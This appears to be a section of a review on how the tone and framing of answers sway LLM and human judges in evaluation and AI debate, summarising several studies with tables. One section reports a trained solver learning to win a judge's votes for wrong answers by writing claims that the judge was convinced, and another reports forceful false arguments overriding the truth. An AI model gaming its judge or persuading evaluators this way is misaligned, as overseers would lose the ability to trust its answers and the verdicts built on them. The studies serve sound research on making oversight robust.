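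An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only the wording. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers without changing whether they were correct. They chose the 20 expressions of uncertainty and the 20 of certainty that language models used most often.

In one task, five model judges had to pick the correct answer from each of 823 pairs. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows the judges' accuracy when neither answer contained an added phrase and when only one did.

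| Judge | No added phrases | Correct answer unsure | Wrong answer unsure | Correct answer certain | Wrong answer certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 67.4% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 70.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 90.9% | 95.1% |

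Every judge penalised uncertainty, but the formulas for d and b show that the hedges hardly affected the judges' ability to tell right from wrong. For Llama-3-8B, the two accuracies with one unsure answer give d ≈ 0.74, the same as with no added phrases, and a preference of b ≈ 0.82 against the unsure answer. For GPT-4o, d is about 1.5 with or without the hedge, and b is about 0.3, which would give the plain answer about 61% of the verdicts if the two answers were otherwise evenly matched.

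The judges also penalised expressions of certainty, though less than expressions of uncertainty. A plain statement such as "5 seconds is equal to 5,000 milliseconds" already sounds confident, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the confidence heuristic. One of the test answers reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which is odd English. Some of the penalty may therefore be for clumsy writing, even though people had checked that the phrases fitted naturally.

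In a second task, the judges could compare a single answer with a reference answer, so they had little need to rely on tone. GPT-4o still accepted only 73.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained a hedge, down from 92.7%. GPT-4-turbo's acceptance rate rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Some of the hedges may have changed what the answer committed to. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a strict judge could reasonably count as declining to answer.

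Human annotators, by contrast, were about equally accurate whatever the tone. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 answers against the references. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for certain ones and 87.0% for unsure ones. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of a few percentage points. The result also doesn't show how people would judge a debate, because these annotators could look up the right answer.

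The penalty for hedging can reverse the result of a close contest. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. A debater that admits doubt could likewise lose to a worse opponent that doesn't.

### Rewriting the whole text in an assertive tone

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a more thorough change of tone than adding a phrase. They took two paraphrases of the same summary and made one more assertive without changing its facts. Five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) then judged which summary was better.

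The assertive summary's share of the verdicts rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points when the prompt asked directly for a verdict, and by 8 to 14 points when the prompt told the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first. The list of criteria may have given the judges more ways to justify preferring the assertive text.

A third prompt made the judges write notes with quoted evidence, which they could not change afterwards, before they scored the summaries. The shift fell to between 0 and 2 points. This prompt seems effective, but it may help less in debates, where judges usually have to choose a side. The judges here could declare a tie, and with this prompt they did so for 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs before any rewriting, while judges asked for a direct verdict almost never did. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the exact sizes of the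 shifts are uncertain.

Rewriting summaries assertively helped them with judges, even though adding expressions of certainty had the opposite effect in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. The two results are compatible if judges like direct prose but dislike explicit claims of confidence. The rewriting may also have made the summaries more fluent, which would be an improvement regardless of tone.

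### References, reputations and emotion

A debater can also seem more authoritative by citing someone else. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Justice or Prejudice?* by adding a book reference, a web address or a quotation from a famous person to answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated the test with newly invented references in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. Using 150 pairs of answers, they added each reference to the better answer in one version and to the worse answer in another.

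The last column of the table is the average share of verdicts for the answer with the reference. It would be 50% if the judge ignored references.

| Judge | Accuracy, no reference | Reference on worse answer | Reference on better answer | Verdicts for answer with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% | 37% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% | 17% |
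| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% | 22% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, was more likely to pick an answer if it had a fake reference. The five judges from 2026 strongly preferred the answer without one. If the researchers had added references only to worse answers, this preference would have looked like excellent judgment.

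The judges' distrust may be partly justified. Some of the fabrications were absurd, including a quotation in which Nelson Mandela explains that a bird leaves its nest, and a judge that recognises a fabrication has good reason to distrust the answer. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real references could show whether the judges distrust sources in general. This matters for debate because a judge that did so would penalise a debater for quoting real evidence.

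Reputation had little effect on the newer judges. When the prompt attributed the worse answer to a famous current model and the better one to an older, weaker model, the 2026 judges changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than they would have by chance. The same was true when the prompt falsely claimed that most people preferred the worse answer.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. The test used pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the clearer answer had an emotional tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. An angry tone changed the most verdicts and a cheerful one the fewest.

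One of the angry answers gives the total as $160, "end of story!" This sounds completely certain, so a forceful tone evidently doesn't guarantee success with current model judges. But the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would be a legitimate reason to mark them down.

Lukassen and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that formatting such as headings and bold type can sway both people and models. Their own tests leave formatting out. An experimenter can remove most of this influence from a debate by allowing only plain text.

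### Confident falsehoods in a debate

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one debater explain the correct answer neutrally while the other defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set designed around common misconceptions. The same model played both debaters and the judge, and the researchers ran the experiment with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

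Each debater wrote one text, and neither could reply to the other. The word limit varied from 30 to 300. The researchers randomised the order of the answers. The judge chose one answer and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

Agarwal and Khanna's confidence-weighted persuasion override rate counts confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones. It is the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts divided by its total confidence in all verdicts. Confidence in a verdict is the judge's own rating, scaled to a maximum of 1, multiplied by the probability the model gave to its choice. If a judge gets three of ten verdicts wrong, with a confidence of 0.9 in each wrong verdict and 0.6 in each right one, the rate is 2.7/(2.7 + 4.2), or 39%, although the judge was wrong only 30% of the time.

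For most models, this rate was lowest with a limit of 90 to 120 words. Above that, it rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Phi-4 also tended to report high confidence when it was wrong. Most models had higher rates on ordinary questions than on those written to be tricky.

The experiment shows that these judges can confidently accept false answers. It can't show that the forceful tone was responsible, because every false answer had that tone and no correct answer did. A judge that believed a common misconception would have chosen the false answer in any tone. The judge was also the same model as the debaters, so it had no extra knowledge to help it catch errors.

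To measure the effect of tone, the researchers would need debates in which both sides are calm, both are forceful, or only the correct side is forceful. If the judge chose the false answer 30% of the time when both sides were calm and 30% when only the false side was forceful, the tone would have made no difference. The lack of a rebuttal also matters, because an opponent's reply should make overconfidence hurt a debater's chances of winning.

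Debate experiments that vary tone alone are scarce. Even the jargon manipulation in the detective debates changed vocabulary rather than certainty.

An experimenter could take finished debates and reword one side to sound more certain, choosing the side with the correct answer in half of them. People would check that the facts and quotations stayed the same. Keeping the opponent's texts fixed would measure how the judge weighs tone, but the opponent could not respond to the new overclaims. A second version would therefore need new rebuttals. Comparing the two versions would show whether rebuttals make overconfidence hurt a debater's chances of winning.

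### When training rewards a claim of victory

Training can teach a model to exploit a judge's weakness for confidence. When Kenton and colleagues trained their solver without an opponent, it began to write claims about the verdict, such as that the judge was convinced, which give no reason to believe the mathematics.

The solver in this setup learned to win votes with wrong answers, but that doesn't prove that these sentences won any. The researchers could test this by deleting the sentences from the solutions and having the judge vote again. If the share of votes fell, the sentences had helped.

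### How sure the judge is

A persuasive text can also affect how much judges trust their verdicts. In the detective debates by Liu and colleagues, 107 of the 369 people rated their confidence at 6 or 7, the highest levels, and fewer than half of those 107 were right. In the manipulated debates, the odds of choosing the manipulated side rose by 19% with each point of confidence. That trend is only just statistically significant (95% interval 0% to 42%), and it doesn't show whether the manipulation made people confident or whether confident people were easier to influence.

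An opponent seems to help keep people's confidence in line with their accuracy. In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's average confidence rose from 57.4% to 73.4% after consultancy, although their accuracy fell. In debates within one subtopic, confidence rose from 58.2% to 67.9%, and accuracy rose too.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast in Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard a single consultant. The score after consultancy was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

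How strongly judges are encouraged to abstain may also matter. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who were merely allowed to abstain were confidently wrong more often with arguments than without them. When the researchers strongly encouraged them to abstain if unsure, arguments made them slightly less likely to be confidently wrong.

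A model judge's confidence is a useful predictor of whether some cues will reverse its verdict, but a poor predictor for others. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. In most tests, an irrelevant cue reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. However, adding an emotional tone or a fake reference to the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. Rechecking only the uncertain verdicts would therefore miss many of the mistakes that tone causes.
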